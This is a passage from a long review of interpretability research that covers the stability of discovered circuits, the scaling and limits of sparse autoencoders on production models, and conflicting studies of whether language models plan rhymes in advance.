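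To measure this, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, which creates new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, so that some appear several times and others not at all. They created 100 such datasets and searched for a circuit with each. The mean Jaccard index across three tasks and three models was 0.561. It was 0.790 with freshly generated prompts and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts, so the bootstrap may make circuits look less stable than they would be on new data.

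Stability was lower in Llama-3.2-1B, a newer Meta model, than in GPT-2 small. But the IOI circuits reported for the instruction-tuned version had only 3 to 12 edges, and their answers differed from the full model's on 69% to 82% of prompts. Low overlap between circuits that match the model this poorly is weak evidence about whether more faithful circuits would overlap.

Méloux and colleagues also note that their measure counts every edge equally. A few important edges could appear in every circuit while many minor ones appear in only some.

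### How much a circuit depends on the researcher

More prompts wouldn't help if two researchers got different circuits because they analysed the same prompts differently. In the single-author preprint *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether this happens for IOI in GPT-2 small. Companies may have to explain high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, so he wanted to know whether two competent auditors would give a regulator the same account of a model.

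Mahale varied seven aspects of the analysis, including the ablation method, the performance metric and the rule for deciding how many edges to keep, using only options from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations he ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the cut-off rule. He then used fixed code to turn each circuit into a simple statement of its size and which layers dominated it.

Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. About 48% of the circuits pointed mainly to early layers and 44% to late ones. Fixing the metric, the most influential choice, reduced the disagreement to 59%. Fixing the prompt sample made almost no difference.

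The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges (a Jaccard index of 0.04). Much of this low overlap comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, from 10 edges to 10,000. Even if a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, their Jaccard index is only 0.001. Based on the number of circuits Mahale lists at each size, about 47% of pairs could not have scored above 0.04, whichever edges they contained.

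Circuit size also helps explain the contradiction about layers. Most of the circuits that pointed to early layers were in the largest size class, and most that pointed to late layers were in the smallest. In Wang and colleagues' account, the model detects the repeated name in earlier layers and copies the answer in later ones, so a heavily pruned circuit could easily keep mostly the final steps. The conflicting results would then describe different parts of the same mechanism.

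Mahale recognized the problem and repeated the comparison, holding size fixed and leaving it out of the statement. The circuits still disagreed about the dominant layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. Automated discovery therefore does give information about where a behaviour happens, but less than one would hope for from a method meant to show this.

### Different edges, same computation?

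Two circuits can share few edges and still carry out the same computation. For example, if two heads both pass on the position of "John" and either is enough, a method that prunes unnecessary edges may keep one head in one run and the other in the next.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is common. They studied how five Pythia models continue repeated sequences of words, as induction heads do. They extracted 75 circuits, using sets of words that ranged from rare to common.

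In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), pairs of circuits extracted from different samples of equally common words had a mean Jaccard index of only 0.385. Yet across the five models, circuits did about as well on another such sample as on their own, with accuracy between 99.0% and 101.7% of the original. In all but the smallest model, the edges that appeared for at least three of the five sets of words alone recovered almost all of a circuit's performance.

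As a positive control, they also trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The same tests detected the difference, so these tests can tell separate mechanisms apart, at least when the contrast is this strong.

But the circuits were not always interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

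Mahale used some of their measures to test whether his IOI circuits were also interchangeable. He compared which prompts each circuit got right, and found that pairs agreed on 60% of them. To see how much of this was coincidence, he calculated Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa was 0.015, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. He concluded that the circuits were not one mechanism described in different ways.

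This is a reasonable objection to assuming that all circuits for a task are equivalent, but it doesn't show that they use different algorithms. A third of his circuits had only 10 edges, and circuits of that size chose the right name about 51% of the time, which is so close to guessing that they would agree only by chance. The larger circuits did much better, but the full model makes almost no mistakes on this task, so nearly all of their errors came from what the method had removed. Two circuits could use the same algorithm and still fail on different prompts because the method removed different parts of each.

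Raw agreement is also weak evidence for the other side. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits in their four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of examples by chance. The researchers' case depends more on the transfer tests and on experiments in which they swapped activations between inputs with rare and common words.

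The two studies may also be compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly used one discovery method with settings fixed for each model, and their circuits mostly worked well. Mahale varied the method itself and included many circuits that didn't work. Researchers could settle the matter for IOI by taking accurate circuits of similar size from several methods and testing whether the circuits' activations are interchangeable.

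Several different circuits might explain a model's behaviour equally well however much data we had, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, in earlier work, Méloux and colleagues checked every possible circuit in tiny networks and found many that reproduced the network's behaviour without error. The instability in larger models is consistent with non-identifiability, but Méloux and colleagues accept that it doesn't prove it, since some of the variation could come from small samples or poor approximations.

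### Function, location and edges

A small circuit study best supports claims about function. One such claim is that GPT-2 small detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it and copies the other name. This claim correctly predicted which extra sentence would confuse the model, and similar steps appeared in the Pythia models. It still applies only to the kinds of sentence researchers have tested. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which different IOI templates produced systematically different circuits, and the same name mover could receive different signals while doing the same job. They also cite evidence that the original circuit fails on some ordinary inputs, which an average of 87% can hide.

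A claim about location, such as "head 9 in layer 9 is a name mover" (counting both from zero), can be sound for one trained network. Anyone can download GPT-2 small and repeat the test. The Pythia results show why such a claim shouldn't be extended even to a later stage of the same training run. The claim also doesn't imply that the head is used only for IOI. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues found that in GPT-2 medium, the circuits for IOI and for a task about the colours of objects share about 78% of their heads.

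Claims about exactly which edges make up a circuit are the hardest to support. Wang and colleagues' 87% figure doesn't test such a claim, because they kept all the connections of each head in the circuit. In the largest Pythia model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, a shared core's accuracy rose by 85 percentage points when they kept all of its components' outgoing connections instead of only the selected edges. A researcher with a list from a single run can claim that those edges are enough to reach a certain accuracy under a certain ablation. To claim that the model uses only those edges, she would have to rule out every other circuit that performs as well. Reporting how much the list changes between runs would at least show how far she is from doing so.

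There is no reason to expect a head in a larger model to do the same job as the head with the same number in GPT-2 small, so a researcher has to restate her hypothesis in terms of what a head does before she can test it on the larger model.

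## Sparse autoencoders, from a one-layer model to a production model

A single attention head or neuron can have several functions, which makes both awkward units for explaining a model. Researchers at Anthropic tried to replace them with features that each represent one thing. In 2023 they tested their method, the sparse autoencoder, on a one-layer model. In 2024 they used small training runs to plan much larger ones on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's production models. The large autoencoders trained successfully and produced many interpretable features. Later tests gave much less support to the stronger claims that these features are the model's own units and that they are more useful than simpler tools.

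### Fitting three features into two neurons

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One hypothesised cause of such mixtures is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*).

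Two neurons can represent three features whose directions point 120° apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the reading along its direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero leaves the right answer. If two features are active at once, each with strength 1, the reading along each one's direction is only 0.5, and if all three are, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at the same time.

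A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its first half, the encoder, assigns each feature a strength f, which is zero or positive. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction d by its strength and adds up the results:

reconstruction = constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training minimises this loss, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖activation − reconstruction‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

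The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Suppose an activation has size a along one feature's direction, and no other feature is involved. If the feature has strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 1, an activation of size 3 gives a feature strength of 2.5, and an activation of size 0.4 gives zero.

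The autoencoder could avoid the sparsity penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long, so Bricken and colleagues fixed every direction's length at 1. The loss doesn't measure whether the directions match human concepts or what the model's later layers do with the activation, so researchers have to test both separately.

### The one-layer pilot

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, partly because small dictionaries take little compute to train. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and focused on one with 4,096 features.

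One of the researchers scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. He formed an interpretation of each, then rated his confidence in it, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the activations and the effects on the logits. He used examples from the whole range of activations, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have just one if you look only at its strongest activations. The median score out of 14 was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, based on 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons.

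To score more features, the team had Claude write an explanation of each one and use it to predict the feature's activations on new text. Claude also used the explanations to predict which tokens a feature makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The researchers also tested whether the features affected the model's output. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active. Removing that feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Replacing the MLP's activations with their reconstructions from the 4,096 features increased the loss by 21% as much as removing the MLP did, so the features recovered 79% of the MLP's reduction in loss.

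Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this showed little about larger models. They wrote of "enormous uncertainty" about how many features and how much data such models would need. In their example, an autoencoder with 100 features for each of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters, and training it might cost more than training the original model. They also had no satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder was working. They hoped that scaling laws, which predict the results of large training runs from small ones, would answer some of these questions.

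### Planning the run on Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) worked out such laws for the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, using training loss as a proxy for dictionary quality. Low loss tended to go with interpretable features, but the researchers had little confidence that it was the best measure.

The cost of training an autoencoder is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. A fixed budget can therefore buy many features with little training, or few features with a lot. The researchers varied both, found the combination with the lowest loss at each budget, and looked at how the best combination changed as the budget grew. Over the range they tested, it approximately followed power laws:

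best number of features ∝ budgetᵅ

best number of steps ∝ budgetᵝ

The number of features times the number of steps gives the budget, so α and β should add up to about 1. Templeton and colleagues found that the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. If α were 0.55 and β were 0.45 (invented values), the best run on a budget 100 times as large would have 12.6 times as many features and 7.9 times as many steps. The lowest achievable loss and the best learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, also followed power laws. The team extrapolated the learning rate to the larger runs and tried a narrow range of values around it.

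They trained three autoencoders, using the scaling laws to set the number of steps for the largest. Many of the features were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features | Dead | Live features, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

An autoencoder's nominal size is a poor guide to how much it has learned. The largest autoencoder had eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about 4.3 times as many live ones. Some "dead" features may just be rare, since a feature for something that comes up once in 100 million tokens would usually count as dead.

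One live feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. When the researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. Raising its activation made Sonnet invent an error message for correct code, and lowering it made Sonnet ignore a real bug.

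These experiments support claims that particular features exist, and the researchers claimed no more than that for their first examples. The dictionary was far from complete. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder. A concept had about an even chance of having its own feature if it appeared around once in every N tokens, where N was the number of live features. By that rule, an autoencoder would need around a billion live features to have an even chance of including a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

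By May 2024, it was fairly clear that researchers could train a sparse autoencoder on a production model and get interpretable features. The scaling laws for the loss helped only with this engineering question. They can predict how well a larger autoencoder will reconstruct activations, but not whether its features correspond to anything the model uses.

### Autoencoders on random networks

If autoencoders find what a model has learned, they should do much worse on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the fully trained models, the same models before training, and copies with weights replaced by random numbers. One kind of copy kept the trained token vectors.

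They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a Llama model write an explanation of each. The model then used each explanation to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in a set of passages. The score was the chance that the model would rank a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, but in the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Scores were near chance when the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so the method could still fail.

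Even a random network gives the word "Rome" the same starting vector each time it occurs, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Rome", and the explanation "active on the word Rome" easily scores well. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. Features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in trained models but not in random networks, and the average score did not reflect this difference.

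So a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The result hardly affects the evidence for the code-error feature, which came from changing the feature and seeing Sonnet's output change as expected.

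The one-layer pilot had included a similar control. Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. They found many single-token features and could make little sense of the others, so they concluded that training the original model had created richer structure. According to Heap and colleagues, automated scores also differed between trained and random models in the pilot. The pilot's control was sound, but its result didn't carry over to larger models, where trained and random models scored nearly the same.

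### Whether the features are the model's own units

Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are only a convenient description. They conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which small dictionaries show in less detail. Their 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, while their 4,096-feature dictionary had three. In Sonnet, a "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest.

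In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders find a unique, complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. They moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features already there, but others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller autoencoder's list was incomplete. They then trained another autoencoder on the feature directions of an existing one, and it often split them into simpler parts, such as "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

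The loss function helps explain this. Suppose the "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" features point at right angles to each other, and each has strength 1 whenever Einstein comes up. Using all three adds 3λ to the loss. A single "Einstein" feature pointing in their combined direction gives the same reconstruction at strength √3, which adds only about 1.73λ. An autoencoder with spare features will therefore tend to use one for a common combination, even if the model represents the parts separately.

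Bricken and colleagues had considered this problem when they found hundreds of features for "the" in different contexts. They accepted that the penalty might have caused them, but thought the model probably did use some combined features. A feature for "the" in physics texts can raise the probability of the nouns that follow "the" in physics more selectively than separate features for "the" and physics could. A combined feature may therefore not be an artefact, and researchers can't tell from the dictionary alone which ones the model uses.

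The learned features also vary with the random seed. In the one-layer study, features had a median correlation of 0.72 with their closest match in a second model trained from a different seed, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the model fixed and changed only the autoencoder's seed. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only around 30% of the features were shared between seeds. The two studies define a match differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but 30% overlap is hard to reconcile with a unique list of features.

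Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. That seems sensible, but it means no longer claiming that the dictionary lists the model's own units, and instead judging it mainly by its usefulness.

### The comparison with simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran such a test in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They were most interested in prompts unlike the training examples, because they expected a feature for the real concept to generalize better than a probe that might pick up accidental patterns.

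The autoencoder features did not beat a linear probe on the raw activations, which was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, and did well on similar prompts, but was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Autoencoders trained on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Probes on the reconstructed activations did worse than probes on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

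One task in one model could be unrepresentative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested autoencoder probes on 113 classification datasets, including under conditions that might favour them, such as scarce data and wrong labels. The probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement.

Defenders of autoencoders can fairly reply that this is the wrong comparison. To train a probe, researchers must already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it, while an autoencoder needs neither. Peng and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The DeepMind team itself found autoencoders fairly helpful for spotting accidental patterns in its datasets. But defenders who make this argument concede some ground,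 because Bricken and colleagues had hoped that autoencoders could also be used to monitor a model for a known danger.

In late 2026, sparse autoencoders are a common tool with well-known faults. The survey by Barez and colleagues covers dead, duplicated and unstable features. It also covers newer related methods such as cross-layer transcoders, which researchers have used to study how a model plans rhymes. Researchers are still studying the random-baseline question, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) revisits.

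### What the pilot could have tested cheaply

The comparison with probes would have needed the fewest resources. Bricken and colleagues could already label Arabic script, base64 and DNA sequences automatically, so they could have trained a linear probe for each label and compared it with the matching feature, including on unusual text. A linear probe on 512 neurons has 513 parameters, while their 4,096-feature autoencoder had about 4.2 million. A one-layer model does not usefully represent harmful intent, so this comparison could not have predicted the Gemma result, but it would have shown early on whether autoencoders had any advantage over probes when labels were available.

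The team could also have run the tests of canonical units. They had trained 90 dictionaries of various sizes, and moving features between them requires no new large training run. Their comparison of two transformers mixed differences between autoencoders with differences between models. Training the same autoencoder twice on one model would have separated the two.

The random-model test could have produced its result only on a larger model. Pythia models of up to about 7 billion parameters were already public when Bricken and colleagues published, and Heap and colleagues used autoencoders trained on only 100 million tokens for their main experiments. An intermediate pilot on a few Pythia sizes could have shown the gap in scores shrinking before anyone used such scores to evaluate Sonnet's features.

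Other problems would have been hard to find in a small study. Bricken and colleagues found only 168 dead features out of 4,096, about 4%, which gave little reason to expect the 65% in the largest Sonnet run. Researchers could not have noticed the missing features for London boroughs in a model too weak to name the boroughs.

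## Rhyme planning in large and small models

Researchers found most of the mechanisms described so far in small models and then looked for them in larger ones, but rhyme planning was reported in a large model first. In 2025, the Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers also reported that the model can choose a rhyming word before it writes the line ending with that word. Others have since looked for this in open models, most of them much smaller, with partly conflicting results.

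### Choosing the last word first

A model that writes one token at a time could rhyme by improvising, writing most of a line without regard to the rhyme and then picking a rhyming word near the end. Or it could plan by choosing the rhyming word at the start and writing a line that leads up to it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku improvised its rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace where "rabbit" came from, they used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. Researchers can therefore use it to trace which features strengthened which others as the model produced a word.

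The trace led back to the line-break token between the two lines. There, features for the "it" sound had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model wrote any of the second line.

A transcoder only approximates the model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked the result by changing the activations of Claude itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, repeating this at successive tokens. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. When they suppressed only the "rabbit" features, both the middle and the end of the line changed, giving "His hunger was a powerful habit".

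The sweep over positions used a single poem. In a broader test, the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. This is good evidence that a word represented at the line break can control how the line ends, but it doesn't show how often the model represents one there without intervention. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

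Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as existence proofs and say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Finding no planning in another model therefore can't refute their claim, but it can show how far the claim extends.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, a model's internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit. The "rabbit" features did both, because they promoted "like a" as well as "rabbit".

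### A readable rhyme that the model doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each model completed 1,200 couplets. They first used probes to predict the last word of the model's line from the activation at a single position.

In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break clearly outperformed one at the first token of the second line, although that token is closer to the rhyme. This advantage tended to grow with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. On ordinary text, by contrast, probe accuracy fell steadily with distance to the predicted token. Eight tokens ahead, about the length of a line, the probes did no better than guessing from token frequency.

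The line break could contain the rhyme simply because attention copied information there from the last word of the first line, so finding the rhyme there doesn't show that all three families learn to plan as they grow. If the first line ends in "fright", a probe can predict that the next line will end in "night" or "light" whether or not the model has planned anything. The model doesn't need the copied information to rhyme, since it can attend to "fright" itself when it reaches the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen make the same point with a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the task requires no planning.

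Ma and Rui used activation patching to test whether the models use the information. One prompt has the first line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and its partner is identical except that it ends in "fear". They patched the state at the line break from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear". They used five such pairs and drew 20 samples from each pair at every layer.

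In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 redirected the rhyme in 63% of samples. Samples from the same pair aren't independent, so Ma and Rui calculated the 95% interval by resampling whole pairs, which gave 48% to 78%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Patching the last word of the first line worked well in early layers but stopped working around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. The model seems to get the rhyme from the word in earlier layers and from the line break in later ones.

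No other model showed this change. The table gives the share of redirected rhymes when Ma and Rui patched every layer at once:

| Model | Patching the last word of line 1 | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, probes could read the rhyme at the line break, but patching the state there had almost no effect. Patching the last word did redirect rhymes in these models, which serves as a positive control. In two of the models, Ma and Rui also replaced the last word's state with zeros or with the state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. These patches almost never produced the other rhyme, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the redirected rhymes.

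The results refute the claim that every model able to rhyme reads the rhyme from the line break. They are weaker evidence about why Gemma-3-27B is different. Ma and Rui connect the difference to scale and architecture, but one trained network isn't enough to separate the effects of either from those of training data or chance.

They also don't show that Gemma-3-27B plans the way Claude did. Ma and Rui measured only how the last word rhymed. The line break might encode just the sound the line has to end with, and that sound might not affect how the model writes the rest of the line.

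### How five heads move the rhyme

Gemma-3-27B has to move information about the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break. Ma and Rui first replaced the output of one attention head at a time, which had no measurable effect. A pilot limited to single-head replacements would therefore have found no heads worth studying.

They then ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by their attention from the line break to the last word. Three heads gave that word at least 95% of their attention. Replacing these three together still had almost no effect, but replacing the top five redirected 46% of rhymes.

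A head can also pick up information from other positions, so Ma and Rui isolated the route with path patching:

1. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the state of its last word replaced by that of "fear", and saved the five heads' outputs at the line break.
2. They ran the original "fright" prompt again and inserted the saved outputs at the line break.

Any change in the rhyme now had to come from the last word and pass through these heads. The heads redirected 57% of rhymes, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the entire state at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect, nor did control heads chosen for how they treat the comma. Replacing MLP outputs at the line break also had no effect.

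So the five heads together are enough to move most of the rhyme information, at least on these prompts. The exact number of heads is less certain, because Ma and Rui chose it and measured its effect on the same five pairs. Sets of five to nine heads all scored between 44% and 57%, so a slightly larger set might have scored best on other prompts.

### Splitting the claim into three

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, a single-author preprint, breaks the claim about Claude into parts that can fail separately:

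- **Position specificity:** changing the features affects the rhyme at only one position.
- **Line-break site:** that position is the line break, several words before the rhyme.
- **Stored plan:** features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

Position specificity alone does not rule out improvisation. If a model picks its rhyme at the last moment, changing its state just before the rhyme will change the rhyming word, while changing it earlier may have no effect.

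Jacopin tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. His method differed from the original in several ways:

| | Lindsey and colleagues | Jacopin |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters |
| Transcoder | 30 million features | At most 2.5 million features |
| How they chose features | Traced back from a word the model wrote | Searched for features that promote rhyming words |
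| What the model had to write | A whole line | Only the next word in the main tests, a whole line in later ones |

The choice of features matters most. Lindsey and colleagues could trace back from "rabbit" to find features active at the line break. Jacopin had no tracing tools for his transcoders, so he chose features by the words they promote. Such a feature can make a model more likely to write "around" without being part of a plan to write it. The features he changed were inactive at the position where changing them worked best.

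He did recover position specificity in all seven combinations. In Gemma 2 2B, adding an "around" feature raised the probability of "around" from about 1 in 20 million to 48% in a poem whose last line began "And found a hidden passage". But the effective position was the end of the prompt, right before the missing word, in six combinations and one token earlier in the seventh. The same change at a line break had no effect. Only two combinations raised the added word's probability above 1%, so in the other five the change would hardly ever have altered the text.

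To interpret the single effective position, Jacopin replaced the chosen feature with random ones in three combinations. In 25 of 30 draws, the random feature's effect on the word it most promoted was also largest at the end of the prompt. Changes there act almost directly on the logits, whereas earlier changes have to reach them through attention. Where the effect peaks is therefore weak evidence about where a model chooses its rhyme.

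The size of the effect was more specific to the chosen features. No random feature raised its own favoured word above 0.3%, compared with 48% and 85% for the chosen features in the two strong combinations. Random directions of matching length also had no noticeable effect on the target word. Splitting the claim showed that the position sweeps in an earlier paper by Jacopin had replicated only the part of the Claude result that improvisation can also explain, although the paper had described them as replicating the result.

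Perhaps the line break had no effect because the model had only one word left to write. Jacopin therefore ended the prompt at the line break, so the model had to write the whole last line. When he added "around" at that point in Gemma 2 2B, it became the first word in 703 of 720 lines. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends in the poem's original rhyme.

The number of lines ending in a rhyme for "around" rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of these lines ended in "around" itself. Without those, the counts were 17 and 23, which do not differ significantly. In his strictest recount, Jacopin left out every line containing "around", and the counts became 17 and 0. Only 17 of the 720 altered lines lacked the word, so the zero is very weak evidence for his interpretation that the intervention removed rhymes the model would have produced on its own.

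His most convincing test uses patching and doesn't depend on a transcoder. He took two poems that were identical until the last word of the third line and replaced one poem's state at the following line break, in every layer, with the other's. Gemma 2 2B then wrote the fourth line, which took on the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases with the patch and 4 of 1,260 without it.

This difference isn't significant either. Jacopin calculates that he could have detected a rate of 1.4%, but that calculation is optimistic because the lines came from only seven pairings of poems. Still, the unpatched model used the poem's own rhyme in 28% of lines. If the model had been reading the rhyme from the line break, the patch should have redirected far more than 11 lines.

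Jacopin ran three kinds of control on the patching, all expected to leave the rhyme unchanged. None was a positive control, such as patching the last word of the third line, which should change the rhyme. Ma and Rui's results partly make up for this. In Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size, patching the last word redirected 78% of rhymes and patching the line break redirected none.

To look for a stored plan, Jacopin examined every active feature at the line breaks of one poem per combination. Features that promote the coming rhyme were about as common there as in the middle of a line, or rarer. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B on the same carrot line as the original study. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the paper also found no evidence that it had planned this.

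Jacopin describes his result as a limit on where the original finding applies, not a refutation of it. He estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than his models, so size alone could explain the difference. A plan could also take a form that his chosen features don't capture. The patching test makes this less likely, but he could run it on only one model because the others rhymed too rarely on suitable poems.

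An earlier version of the preprint concluded that the models improvise. Jacopin withdrew that conclusion after reviewers pointed out that failing to recover a plan does not show that the models have none.

### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

The patching studies tested where a model reads its rhyme, but not whether the rhyme affects the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for this effect, called backward planning, in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They started with a task where the model has to plan only one word ahead. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an", because the word after it is "accountant".

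The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" when it was needed. The larger model had features for "accountant" that were active before it produced the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely but hardly affected sentences that needed "a", the more common article. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, multiplying the features by five corrected many of the errors, so these models already had part of the mechanism.

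In couplets, however, the larger models wrote most of the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect the end of a line of poetry directed attention back to the first line, and the models got the rhyming sound from there.

Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the sound features at the end of the first line with those of another rhyme. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, about 40% of the new lines ended in the new rhyme, which they count as forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the new line and the original one, and had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the new line to lead up to the new rhyme, that line should have made the rhyme easier to produce, but the model produced it about equally often after either line.

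They did find some planning over short distances. A feature for "night" sometimes became active before the model wrote "in the night", so the model may have prepared the last few words together. Such features were more common in the larger models but appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a much stronger conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and describe planning of this kind as universal. They redirected rhymes with a steering vector, which they calculated from the average activations over many first lines:

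steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

The vector was added at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the middle of the line changed as well as the last word.

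The test for backward planning removed the last word from a second line the model had written, then had the model complete that line without seeing the first. If the model had written the line without regard to the rhyme, it should do no better than chance at finding a word that rhymes with the first line. All 23 models beat chance, and lines written under steering toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme nearly as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

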